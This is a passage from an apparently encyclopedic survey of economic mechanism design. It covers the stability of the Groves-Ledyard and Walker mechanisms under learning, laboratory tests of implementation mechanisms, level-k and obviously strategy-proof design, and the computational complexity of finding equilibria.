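> τᵢ = κ*y*/*n* + (γ/2) × [((*n* − 1)/*n*) × (*m*ᵢ − μᵢ)² − σᵢ²].

Here μᵢ is the average of the other players' messages and σᵢ² is their variance. Each player pays an equal share of the cost plus a penalty for differing from the others' average. The variance term, which *i* cannot affect, returns the penalties to the group. The planner chooses the punishment parameter γ.

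Walker arranges the players in a circle, and player *i* pays

> τᵢ = (κ/*n* + *m*ᵢ₋₁ − *m*ᵢ₊₁) × *y*.

Each player therefore faces a personal price per unit, which depends only on the two neighbours' messages. The prices always add up to κ, because each message raises one neighbour's price and lowers the other's by the same amount. In equilibrium, everyone wants the same quantity at their own price, an outcome called a *Lindahl allocation*. Nobody is worse off in equilibrium than without the public good, since any player could bring the total down to zero and pay nothing. The Groves-Ledyard mechanism does not guarantee this, so Walker's looks better in theory.

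### How the punishment parameter affects convergence

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol are choosing how much street lighting to buy at a cost of 6 per unit. The benefits of *y* units are 7*y* − *y*² for Alice, 8*y* − *y*² for Bob and 9*y* − *y*² for Carol. An extra unit is worth 24 − 6*y* to the three of them together, which equals its cost when *y* = 3.

In the Groves-Ledyard mechanism, each player raises their message until the benefit of a little more lighting equals a third of its cost plus the increase in the penalty. Writing *b*ᵢ for 7, 8 or 9, this means

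> *b*ᵢ − 2*y* = 2 + (2γ/3) × (*m*ᵢ − μᵢ).

If *S*ᵢ is the sum of the other two messages, player *i*'s best reply is

> *m*ᵢ = [3(*b*ᵢ − 2) + (γ − 6)*S*ᵢ] / (2γ + 6).

In the only equilibrium, Alice asks for 1 − 1/γ, Bob for 1 and Carol for 1 + 1/γ, for a total of 3 units whatever the value of γ.

Now suppose that each player replies to the messages of the previous round. Adding up the three best replies shows that the gap between the total and 3 is multiplied by (γ − 6)/(γ + 3) in each round. If the first total is 4, the next ones are as follows:

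| Punishment parameter γ | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.75 | 4.56 | 1.05 | 5.44 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.20 | 3.64 | 2.49 | 3.41 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 15 | 4 | 3.50 | 3.25 | 3.13 | 3.06 |

When γ is small, each player tries to correct the total alone. If the total is too high, all three cut their requests at once and it falls too far. If γ is below 1.5, the error grows and play moves away from the equilibrium. At γ = 6, these corrections balance the wish to stay close to the others, so each player has one best message whatever the others do. Above 6, the penalty for differing from the others matters more, so each player raises or lowers their request when the others do.

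As the penalty γ grows, players of this kind mostly copy one another's average and move towards the equilibrium more slowly. At γ = 100, each round removes only about 9 per cent of the error.

### Why Walker's mechanism overshoots

In Walker's mechanism, the best replies in the same example are

> Alice: 2.5 − 0.5*m*(Bob) − 1.5*m*(Carol)
>
> Bob: 3 − 1.5*m*(Alice) − 0.5*m*(Carol)
>
> Carol: 3.5 − 0.5*m*(Alice) − 1.5*m*(Bob)

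In equilibrium, Alice and Carol each ask for 2/3 and Bob asks for 5/3. They get 3 units, at prices of 1 for Alice, 2 for Bob and 3 for Carol. But the three replies add up to 9 minus twice the previous total, so any error doubles and changes sign. A total of 3.1 leads to 2.8, then 3.4, 2.2 and 4.6. The planner has no parameter that can dampen these swings. Healy shows that with quadratic benefits and *n* players, a common error grows by a factor of *n* − 1 in each round, so the problem is worse in larger groups.

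Players can also cycle instead of converging. If they reply to the average of the last two rounds, and each asked for a third of a unit too much in both, the total repeats the sequence 4, 4, 1 forever. If they start with unequal errors, their messages keep drifting apart. *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, by Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer, finds that in randomly generated games, cycles of best replies predict when six well-known learning rules will fail to converge.

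Other mechanisms share this problem with Walker's. J. S. Jordan proved in 1986 that mechanisms whose equilibria are Walrasian allocations have unstable equilibria in some economies, under broad assumptions about the mechanism and about how players adjust. According to Healy, Taesung Kim proved a similar result for Lindahl allocations in 1987. The planner has to fix the rules before knowing people's preferences, and some preferences will make the equilibria under those rules unstable. Kim also found that some mechanisms reach Lindahl allocations by step-by-step adjustment in a narrower class of economies, where people's utility is the value of the public good plus their money, as in the lighting example.

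### What happened in the laboratory

Chen and Tang published the first systematic comparison of the Groves-Ledyard and Walker mechanisms in *Learning and Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Public Goods Provision* (1998). They tested the Groves-Ledyard mechanism with γ = 1 and γ = 100, running seven separate sessions of 100 rounds for each value. The version with γ = 100 did far better than the one with γ = 1, which did better than Walker's mechanism. This ranking held for efficiency, closeness to the best level of the public good, and convergence and stability, and all the differences were highly significant.

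Chen and Tang suggest that instability was only part of the reason. Small departures from equilibrium reduced players' payoffs less in Walker's mechanism, so players had less reason to learn the right message. The subjects also seem to have learned in a cruder way than by forecasting one another's messages and replying to those forecasts. In the two less stable treatments, a forecasting model's errors were almost twice as large as those of models in which people repeat choices that have earned them high payoffs.

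Healy compared five mechanisms, with four sessions for each. In every session, five students at the California Institute of Technology played the same mechanism together 50 times. They knew their own benefits but not the others', and a calculator showed them what they would earn from any messages they typed in. The best level of the public good was about 4.8 units. Healy set γ at 100 in the Groves-Ledyard mechanism. With these benefits, the mechanism is stable if γ is above 30, and if γ is above 80, players raise or lower their messages when the others do.

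Play quickly came close to the equilibrium in the Groves-Ledyard mechanism but never settled in Walker's. Under both mechanisms, the average level of the public good was statistically indistinguishable from the best level in 35 of the 50 rounds, but under Walker's, individual groups swung widely around that average. Walker's mechanism guarantees in equilibrium that nobody loses by taking part, yet in 38 rounds its efficiency was not significantly higher than if the group had bought nothing, and in 4 of those it was significantly lower.

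In the best-fitting of the simple models Healy tried, players best respond to average play over the last five rounds. This model predicted behaviour better than Nash equilibrium did in the mechanisms where play did not settle. Under the Groves-Ledyard mechanism, the two predictions soon became too similar to tell apart.

The most efficient of the five was a direct mechanism with payments that make truth-telling dominant. Each player described their benefits with two numbers, and whatever the others reported, a line of false reports earned as much as the truth. Players told the exact truth in 54 per cent of their reports, and most of their other reports lay close to that line. In 200 rounds, the five members of a group never all told the truth at the same time. Yet in 94 per cent of the combinations of reports over the last twelve rounds, no player could have gained more than 5 units of the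 experimental currency by switching to the truth. Players typically earned over 300 units.

These players had learned to avoid messages that cost them money, but many still sent weakly dominated ones. Healy concludes that theorists should not rule out equilibria merely because they involve weakly dominated messages. That is a problem for mechanisms that implement non-monotonic rules by assuming players never send such messages.

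### Mechanisms built to converge

A game is *supermodular* if a higher message from one player never makes a higher message less attractive to another. The lighting example is supermodular when γ is at least 6. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts proved in 1990 that players in such games end up between the lowest and the highest equilibrium under a very wide range of learning rules. The rules need only make players eventually give up messages that do consistently badly against the others' recent play. If there is only one equilibrium, players reach it.

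A planner can try to design such a game. *A family of supermodular Nash mechanisms implementing Lindahl allocations* (Chen 2002) does so for public goods. Mathevet (2010) gives a general method for players who have private information and whose utility is the value they place on the outcome plus the money they receive. If a mechanism works but gives players some reason to move in opposite directions, the planner can often add a payment that outweighs that reason. For example, the planner could pay Alice in proportion to her own report multiplied by the difference between Bob's report and its expected value. If Bob tells the truth, this payment is zero on average whatever Alice reports, so it doesn't change her reason to be truthful. But if Bob's reports are higher than expected, the payment gives her a reason to raise hers. A large payment can also create new equilibria, so Mathevet looks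 for conditions under which only one remains.

Chen and Gazzale (2004), in *When Does Learning in Games Generate Convergence to Nash Equilibria?*, tested whether supermodularity matters in practice. They used a version of Hal Varian's *compensation mechanism* for a producer whose output harms a neighbour. The producer names the amount *p*₁ that the neighbour will receive for each unit produced, while the neighbour names the tax *p*₂ that the producer will pay on each unit. Both pay a penalty if the numbers differ, and then the producer decides how much to make. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, both name 16 and production is efficient. Without the mechanism, efficiency would be 68 per cent.

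The producer's best reply is always to match the neighbour's number. The neighbour's depends on the strength β of the neighbour's penalty:

> *p*₂ = [960 + (β − 20)*p*₁] / (β + 40).

The game is supermodular if β is at least 20, because the neighbour's best reply then never falls when the producer's number rises. Chen and Gazzale compared penalties of 0, 18, 20 and 40. In each session, six producers and six neighbours played 60 rounds. Each round paired them at random, so they had little reason to try to influence a partner's later choices.

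Play came significantly closer to equilibrium with penalties (β) of 18, 20 and 40 than with no penalty. Raising the penalty from 18 to 20 made no significant difference, although the game is supermodular at 20 and not at 18. Raising it from 20 to 40 made no significant difference either. By the formula, if the producer's number rises by 1, the neighbour's best reply falls by 0.5 when β is 0 and by only 0.03 when it is 18, stays the same when it is 20, and rises by 0.25 when it is 40. Play seems to get closer to equilibrium when players don't react too strongly to one another, in either direction. But a larger β also makes the neighbour lose more from a mistake, which may account for some of the improvement.

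Healy and Mathevet (2012), in *Designing stable mechanisms for economic environments*, argue that planners who want Lindahl or Walrasian allocations should aim for *contractive* mechanisms instead of supermodular ones. In a contractive mechanism, the best replies to two different sets of messages are always closer together than the messages themselves, so each round of best replies brings players nearer to a single equilibrium. Supermodularity alone does not ensure this. Suppose two players can each name any number from −10 to 10, and each one's best reply is double the other's number, capped at those limits. This game is supermodular and has an equilibrium at zero, but if both players start even slightly above zero, their numbers double each round until both reach 10, which is another equilibrium.

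The lighting example with γ = 2 is the opposite case, because it is contractive but not supermodular. But the Groves-Ledyard mechanism does not produce Lindahl allocations. Healy and Mathevet prove that a mechanism that produces Lindahl or Walrasian allocations cannot be contractive if each player's message is a single number. They therefore let players send longer messages, which also makes it possible to balance the budget out of equilibrium.

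### Adaptive play in the canonical mechanism

Cabrales (1999), in *Adaptive dynamics and the implementation problem with complete information*, found that naive adaptive players converge in Maskin's canonical mechanism, and that the result is stable. This happens even though, in the majority vote described earlier, players who break up a false consensus end up in the modulo game, where somebody always wants to change their number. Cabrales takes this as a reason to doubt the common complaint that the mechanism is too complex. Players also converge in a mechanism that relies on repeated deletion of dominated messages, but the result is less stable.

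As Banerjee and colleagues point out, Cabrales's result requires players to choose each of their best replies with positive probability. This lets them eventually leave the modulo game by chance, but it could take a very long time. Even in the three-person vote between two options, each voter has 48 possible messages, so there are 110,592 combinations of messages.

In Cabrales and Serrano (2011), *Implementation in adaptive better-response dynamics*, players may move to any message that improves on their current one given what the others are doing, not only to the best one. Play can drift away from an equilibrium if a player has another message that does equally well, so the planner needs strict equilibria to make sure that play stops at the right outcome.

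Maskin's argument then needs a small change. At a strict equilibrium, any outcome a player could get by deviating is strictly worse for that player. If that remains true when preferences change, the equilibrium survives and the rule must keep the outcome. So the rule may drop the outcome only if somebody who used to strictly prefer it to an alternative no longer does. This is *quasimonotonicity*, one of the two conditions that Tumennasan found for players whose errors become rare. The other was that the rule never selects anybody's worst outcome. Cabrales and Serrano prove that the two conditions together are necessary and sufficient for play to stop at the right outcome.

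*Stochastically stable implementation* (2011) lets players make occasional mistakes too. If all mistakes are equally likely and there are at least five people, a planner in an exchange economy can still implement efficient social choice functions that guarantee everyone a minimum.

Mechanisms that rely on weak dominance do less well. Cabrales and Ponti (2000), in *Implementation, Elimination of Weakly Dominated Strategies and Evolutionary Dynamics*, studied Sjöström's mechanism, which looked promising for real players because it needs only two rounds of deletion. They found that learning rules under which messages with higher payoffs spread faster can lead to equilibria with the wrong outcome. A weakly dominated message does worse only against certain messages from the other players. If those disappear first, it no longer does worse and can survive. Players who always move towards a best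 reply reach the right outcome if every message is in use at the start.

### Learning from regret

Many learning rules lead to correlated equilibria more reliably than to Nash equilibria. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2000 that a rule called *regret matching* leads to correlated equilibria. Suppose Alice works out how much more she would have earned by reporting state 2 in every round in which she reported state 1. If this amount is positive, it is her regret, and her probability of switching to state 2 is proportional to it. She needs to know her own payoffs and what the others did, but not their preferences.

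If everyone follows this rule, their regrets shrink towards zero. In the long run, Alice could not have gained by replacing one of her messages with another every time she sent it. This is exactly what correlated equilibrium requires, so the frequencies with which the players send each combination of messages approach the set of correlated equilibria. They may never settle on a Nash equilibrium, but if every correlated equilibrium gives the right outcome, the share of rounds with a wrong outcome still falls to zero.

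Banerjee and colleagues' mechanism, with its lotteries and fines, has this property for every monotonic social choice function. Monotonicity is also necessary, because every Nash equilibrium is a correlated one. Each player reports the whole state twice. The second report determines the outcome, and the part of the first report about a player's own tastes can challenge anyone's second report, including the player's own. The proof that nobody's second report leads to a wrong outcome has three steps:

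1. If a second report would lead to a wrong outcome, monotonicity ensures that the true tastes of at least one player challenge it.
2. If that player is someone else, the sender is certain to pay a large fine and would do better to report the true state.
3. If only the sender's own tastes challenge it, the others have a reason to report those tastes correctly in their first reports, because they would otherwise risk a tiny fine. Their reports then expose the sender to a large fine, which the sender can avoid by telling the truth.

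Banerjee and colleagues simulated a trade between a buyer who values a good at 12 or 20 and a seller whose cost is 2 or 8. The price should be 6 if the value and cost are both low, and 10 otherwise. In the simulations the true value is 12 and the true cost is 8, so the right price is 10. If both players reported low numbers, the seller would have to sell at 6 and lose 2. The seller can challenge this by offering to sell half a unit for 3, which loses only 1. A seller whose cost was 2 would not make the offer, because it would earn 2 instead of 4.

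The simulated players began by choosing messages at random and then followed their regrets:

| Mechanism | Rounds needed to converge |
|---|---|
| Banerjee and colleagues | about 200 |
| Chen and colleagues' finite mechanism for Nash equilibrium | typically 2,500 or more |
| Variant of that mechanism which keeps a small chance of a lottery | about 5,000 |

Players also paid much more in fines under the slower mechanisms while they were learning. The third mechanism implements the function only virtually, and its lotteries keep causing payments even after the players have learned to tell the truth.

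The comparison covers only one state of one example, so the differences may be smaller elsewhere. The simulated rule also differs from the one in Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem. As Banerjee and colleagues describe it, players compare each message with everything they have done so far, instead of with one other message at a time. Players can have no regret of this broader kind without being in a correlated equilibrium, so the theorem does not guarantee the convergence that the simulations show. Even 200 rounds is a long time for people to spend learning a game, and Healy's subjects played only 50.

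## Whether the strategies are too complex to find

Critics who call these mechanisms too complex may mean that the messages are too long, that choosing one takes too much reasoning about other people, or that nobody could compute an equilibrium. In *Strategically Simple Mechanisms*, Börgers and Li (2019) treat these as separate kinds of complexity, and a mechanism can have one without the others. In a double auction, each trader names only a price, but choosing it well means guessing what the other trader will guess. In the canonical mechanism, the messages are very long, but an equilibrium message is easy to describe because it gives the true state and the outcome the social choice rule selects in that state.

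### Long messages

Suppose three voters rank ten options without ties. Each voter has 10! = 3,628,800 possible rankings, so there are (10!)³ possible states. In the canonical mechanism, each voter announces a state, one of ten outcomes and one of three integers, and so has about 1.4 × 10²¹ possible messages. Saijo (1988), in *Strategy Space Reduction in Maskin's Theorem*, cut the three rankings in each message to two, which leaves (10!)² × 10 × 3, or about 4.0 × 10¹⁴ messages.

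The task is easier than it looks from these counts, because a canonical message is short. It consists of three lists of ten names, one more name and a number. Saijo's version helps more in large groups. With 100 voters, Maskin's mechanism requires each of them to list 1,000 names in order, while Saijo's requires only 20. The length of a message also depends on how much the planner already knows. If only three states are possible, a player can report the state in one word.

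Maskin and Sjostrom don't present these mechanisms as realistic, and they concede that sending the planner a full description of the state may be costly and slow. They point out that in Hurwicz's original theory of 1960, messages described only the trades people were willing to make, and that later theorems concerned how little information a price system needs.

Jackson raised a different objection in 1992. He wrote of a "nagging criticism" that the mechanisms in the general proofs have "unnatural" features, and he asked theorists to find out what can be implemented without them. His two proposals, the best response property and boundedness, are meant to ensure that players have a sensible message to choose, and they do not limit length.

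### Players who think only a few steps ahead

Nash equilibrium assumes that players forecast one another correctly, and the usual justification is that they learn to do so through practice. Vincent Crawford argues in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* that this justification is weak for mechanisms, because a planner often creates a game nobody has played before and may need it to work the first time.

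*Level-k* models describe such inexperienced players. A level-0 player acts on instinct, and the theorist has to specify this instinctive behavior, called the *anchor*. A level-1 player believes the others are level-0 players and best responds to them, a level-2 player believes the others are level-1 players and best responds to them, and so on.

Suppose Alice and Bob trade a machine in a double auction. Her cost and his value are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If his bid is at least as high as her ask, they trade at the average of the two. If level-0 traders name prices at random, a level-1 buyer bids two thirds of his value, and a level-1 seller asks for two thirds of her cost plus 33⅓. If the machine costs Alice 10 and is worth 50 to Bob, a level-1 Alice asks for 40. A level-1 Bob bids 33, so they don't trade, but a level-2 Bob bids 44, and they trade at 42. So whether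 they trade depends on Bob's level of reasoning as well as his value.

De Clippel, Saran and Serrano (2019), in *Level-k Mechanism Design*, ask which social choice functions a planner can implement when players have private information and may have any level from 1 up to some limit of at least 2. Even though these players' forecasts are wrong, the function must still be *Bayesian incentive compatible*, which means that in its direct mechanism, telling the truth is best on average for a player who expects the others to do so.

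The proof considers a level-2 Bob, who best responds to a level-1 Alice. Since the mechanism works for these levels, his message gets him what the function prescribes for his true tastes. He could get what it prescribes for other tastes by sending the message a level-2 Bob with those tastes would send. Since his own message is a best response, he can't gain on average by doing this. If he were indifferent between the two messages, both would be level-2 choices, and the function would have to prescribe the same outcomes for both tastes. Truth-telling must therefore be strictly better whenever a false report would change the prescribed outcomes.

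The double auction seems to contradict this, but de Clippel and colleagues point out that the conflict arises only if both traders are certain to be level 1. In that case, a Bob with a value of 50 bids 33⅓ and has no chance of trading, because no seller asks for less. He would do better to bid like someone with a value of 75. A planner who can't rule out level 2 traders must either respect incentive compatibility or let the outcome depend on how cleverly people reason.

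The strict version of the condition is also sufficient if the anchor is the truth. A level-1 player then expects honest reports and answers honestly, so a level-2 player does too, and the direct mechanism works at every level. If people instead expect instinctive players to choose at random, the planner can sometimes solve the problem by asking each player to send a number between −1 and 1 along with the report. The planner uses the report only if the number is on a short published list, and otherwise replaces it with tastes drawn at random from their known distribution. A level-1 player thinks the others' numbers will almost certainly miss the list, and so faces the same odds as if the others had reported honestly. This method works when players' tastes are independent and each player cares only about their own, but de Clippel and colleagues warn that it fails if people expect even an instinctive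 player to pick a number from the list.

The anchor excludes bad equilibria here, and monotonicity plays no part. In the agreement mechanism, a unanimous lie is an equilibrium because each player expects the others to lie, but players who start from the truth never form that expectation. The anchor also makes robustness easier to achieve. In *Continuous Level-k Mechanism Design* (2021), the same three economists find that tolerating small mistakes in the planner's model adds almost nothing to the conditions, whereas Oury and Tercieux found it very demanding under equilibrium play.

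So the planner has to know where people's reasoning starts. Saran (2016), in *Bounded depths of rationality and implementation with complete information*, drops the assumption that the planner knows this and finds that the same functions are implementable whatever the upper limit on players' reasoning, as long as it is at least two steps. The set of such functions is also small, and if players' preferences can vary independently, a function must be strategy-proof and meet further conditions to belong to it.

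The canonical mechanism can fail even with a truthful anchor. Level-1 players who expect a truthful consensus have many equally good messages, and if they choose different ones, they may end up in the modulo game. A small fine for pointless dissent would give them a reason to report truthfully.

### Mechanisms that need less thought

Even a dominant strategy can be hard to recognise. In 2017 Shengwu Li defined a strategy as *obviously dominant* if, at any point where a player might depart from it, the worst result of following it is at least as good as the best result of departing. A mechanism that gives everyone such a strategy is *obviously strategy-proof*.

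Suppose a painting is worth 10 to Alice, and Bob is the only other bidder. In a sealed second-price auction, bidding 10 is dominant but not obviously dominant, because the worst result of bidding 10 is a gain of 0, while the best result of bidding 8 is winning and paying nothing. To see that 10 is never worse, she has to compare the two bids separately for each bid Bob might make. If the price instead rises until one of them drops out, she can skip the case-by-case reasoning and just compare leaving now, which gives her 0, with staying until 10, which gives her at least 0.

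In *A Theory of Simplicity in Games and Mechanism Design*, Pycia and Troyan (2016) show that obviously strategy-proof mechanisms are essentially "millipede games", in which players take turns either to claim something on offer or to pass. Some of these games are still hard to play because a player may have to look far ahead to see why passing is safe. A stricter version of obvious strategy-proofness removes the need for this foresight. *Are simple mechanisms optimal when agents are unsophisticated?* asks whether a planner facing unsophisticated players should always choose a mechanism from these classes, given that the planner cannot predict how they would play any other.

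All these conditions are stronger than strategy-proofness, so the dictatorship theorem also applies to them in voting over three or more outcomes. Börgers and Li propose a weaker condition that allows players a little reasoning. A mechanism is *strategically simple* if each player can find a best choice from a belief about the others' preferences and the assumption that the others avoid dominated strategies, without considering what the others believe.

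The main example is a price cap. The planner sets a maximum price, such as 80. Alice may refuse to sell or name any price up to 80, and Bob then accepts or refuses. Bob's choice is trivial. Alice needs to consider how much Bob might pay, but not what he thinks about her. If her cost is 10 and his value is 50, she might ask for 45 and sell, whereas a posted price of 80 would prevent the trade. Posted prices are the only dominant-strategy mechanisms here if the planner neither adds nor takes money and nobody can be made to trade at a loss.

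Strategic simplicity still restricts the planner a good deal. In this trading problem, one side must propose the terms and the other accept or refuse. More generally, if enough preferences and beliefs are possible, the mechanism must be a "local dictatorship". This means that when each player is limited to certain messages, one player decides the outcome, but which player decides may depend on the messages available. The other players can still have influence. For example, one person could pick two candidates from a longer list and leave the others to choose between them by majority. With two voters and three options, a strategically simple mechanism can treat both voters alike, which no dominant-strategy mechanism can do in that setting.

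Maskin's energy mechanism requires no more thought than this in the two states that can occur. The Abreu-Matsushima mechanism is at the other extreme, since it requires players to go through many rounds of reasoning about each other's reasoning.

### Computing an equilibrium

Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved in 2006 that finding a Nash equilibrium is complete for a class of problems called PPAD. This means that a fast method for finding equilibria in all games would solve every problem in the class quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. A typical PPAD problem is to start from one end of a path in an enormous network of one-way links and find another end. Each point has at most one link in and one out, so another end must exist, but following the path to it may take impractically long. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng soon extended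 the result to two-player games.

This is a serious objection to Nash equilibrium as a prediction for arbitrary games, because it is hard to believe that players will find an equilibrium that a computer can't. But the theorem concerns the worst cases, and the planner chooses the game. The canonical mechanism has an equilibrium that the planner can describe in the instructions. Players can check it without searching through 10²¹ messages, because the rule for lone dissenters ensures that nobody can gain by leaving a truthful consensus.

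The planner must also rule out bad equilibria. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel showed in 1989 that even deciding whether a game has more than one equilibrium is NP-hard, so the planner could not hope to do this by testing large games one by one. Maskin's proof makes such tests unnecessary for pure equilibria, because it covers every state at once.

If the rule selects several outcomes, each has a truthful equilibrium, and players who disagree about which outcome is best still have to settle on one. In mechanisms such as Walker's, the players lack information about one another's benefits, which more computing power would not give them.

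### The canonical mechanism in the laboratory

Cabrales, Charness and Corchón (2003), in *An experiment on Nash implementation*, tested a version of the canonical mechanism with three players, three states and three outcomes. They chose a rule that always gives one player the best outcome, one the second-best and one the worst:

| State | Right outcome | Player 1's ranking | Player 2's ranking | Player 3's ranking |
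|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | *a* | *abc* | *bca* | *cab* |
| Yellow | *c* | *bca* | *cab* | *abc* |
| Green | *b* | *cab* | *abc* | *bca* |

Each player announced a colour, an outcome and an integer from 1 to 3. If all three named the same colour, they got the right outcome for it. If only two did, the third could change that outcome only if they were the player who would rank it first in the state the other two announced. For example, if the state was yellow but the other two said "red", player 1 could get *b* instead of *a* by saying "yellow". If all three colours differed, a modulo game decided the outcome.

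The experimenters ran four sessions at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, each with 15 people who played ten rounds in changing groups of three. They drew the state from a box of coloured cards and showed it to everyone. A player's best outcome was worth 1,500 pesetas, the second 1,000 and the worst 500, and the experimenters paid each person for one round chosen at random. In two of the sessions, a lone dissenter who could not change the outcome paid a fine of 100 or 200 pesetas. With the fine, naming the true colour is strictly best for each player when the others name it.

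| | No fine | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that got the right outcome | 68% | 80% |
| True reports by the player for whom it was best | 93% | 90% |
| True reports by the player for whom it was second-best | 55% | 66% |
| True reports by the player for whom it was worst | 23% | 44% |
| Groups that played a pure Nash equilibrium | 13% | 20% |
| Groups that ended up in the modulo game | 18% | 7% |

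A planner who ignored the players and always chose the outcome for the most common colour would have been right at most 60 per cent of the time in any session. Both versions did significantly better, and the fine significantly improved the results. The results showed no clear trend over the ten rounds.

The players seem to have understood the rules fairly well. Asking for anything but one's favourite outcome is weakly dominated, and 84 per cent of requests were for the player's favourite. However, only 34 of the 60 players asked for theirs in every round.

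Yet they rarely played the equilibrium. The mechanism usually succeeded because it needs only two true reports out of three, and the player who liked the right outcome best almost always told the truth. Larger groups have proportionally less room for false reports, since all but one of the players must agree. If each player independently told the truth 90 per cent of the time, a group of three would have enough true reports 97 per cent of the time, a group of ten 74 per cent and a group of thirty only 18 per cent. Cabrales and colleagues hope that in larger groups people who dislike risk would tell the truth to avoid the modulo game.

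The worst-off player's true reports are hard to explain by money alone, because if the favoured player tells the truth, the worst-off player can never gain by doing the same and may lose. Cabrales and colleagues calculate that mild risk aversion and a taste for honesty worth about 190 pesetas would account for the choices. They also suggest that when the mechanism failed, it may have done so because the goal seemed unfair to the worst-off player. Selfish incentives seem at least as important, since the fine nearly doubled that player's rate of truth-telling without making the goal any fairer.

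The experiment is evidence against the objection that people can't cope with the mechanism's structure, but it hardly tests whether they can cope with long messages. There were only 27 possible messages, and the players had tables showing the payoff from each combination.

### Theory and practical design

Economists who redesign real institutions rarely start from Maskin's mechanism. In *Minimalist Market Design*, Sönmez (2023) classifies Nash implementation as pure basic research, aimed at understanding rather than use. He attributes this only partly to the complexity of the canonical mechanism. He also thinks that any approach that relies on people reaching an equilibrium, under strong assumptions about their rationality, is already some way from practice.

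His own method is to start with an existing institution, ask what the people who run it want it to achieve, and change only the parts that get in the way. He and others have used it for school places, kidney exchanges and army postings. Another of his examples is the system that matches new American doctors with hospitals, which Alvin Roth and Elliott Peranson redesigned. The aim was a stable match, in which no doctor and hospital would both rather have each other than what they got. When couples want jobs near each other, a stable match may not exist, and no procedure that looks for one can make honesty a dominant strategy for everybody. An implementation theorist might have stopped there, but Roth and Peranson ran their procedure on several years of real data and found a stable match every time. In simulations, almost no doctor could gain by lying. The new system was first used for the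 1998 match.

Defenders of the abstract theory usually say that it marks the limits of what any institution can do. This works for the necessity results, because the proof that a rule must be monotonic doesn't rely on the canonical mechanism or its oddities. The sufficiency results are less useful to a practitioner. They show that some mechanism works in theory, but the one they provide may be unusable, and there may be no better one.

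Even the limits depend on how people behave, because they apply to institutions whose results are Nash equilibria among players who care only about outcomes. In the Barcelona experiment, players reached the right outcome 148 times, but in 115 of those cases their messages did not form a pure Nash equilibrium.
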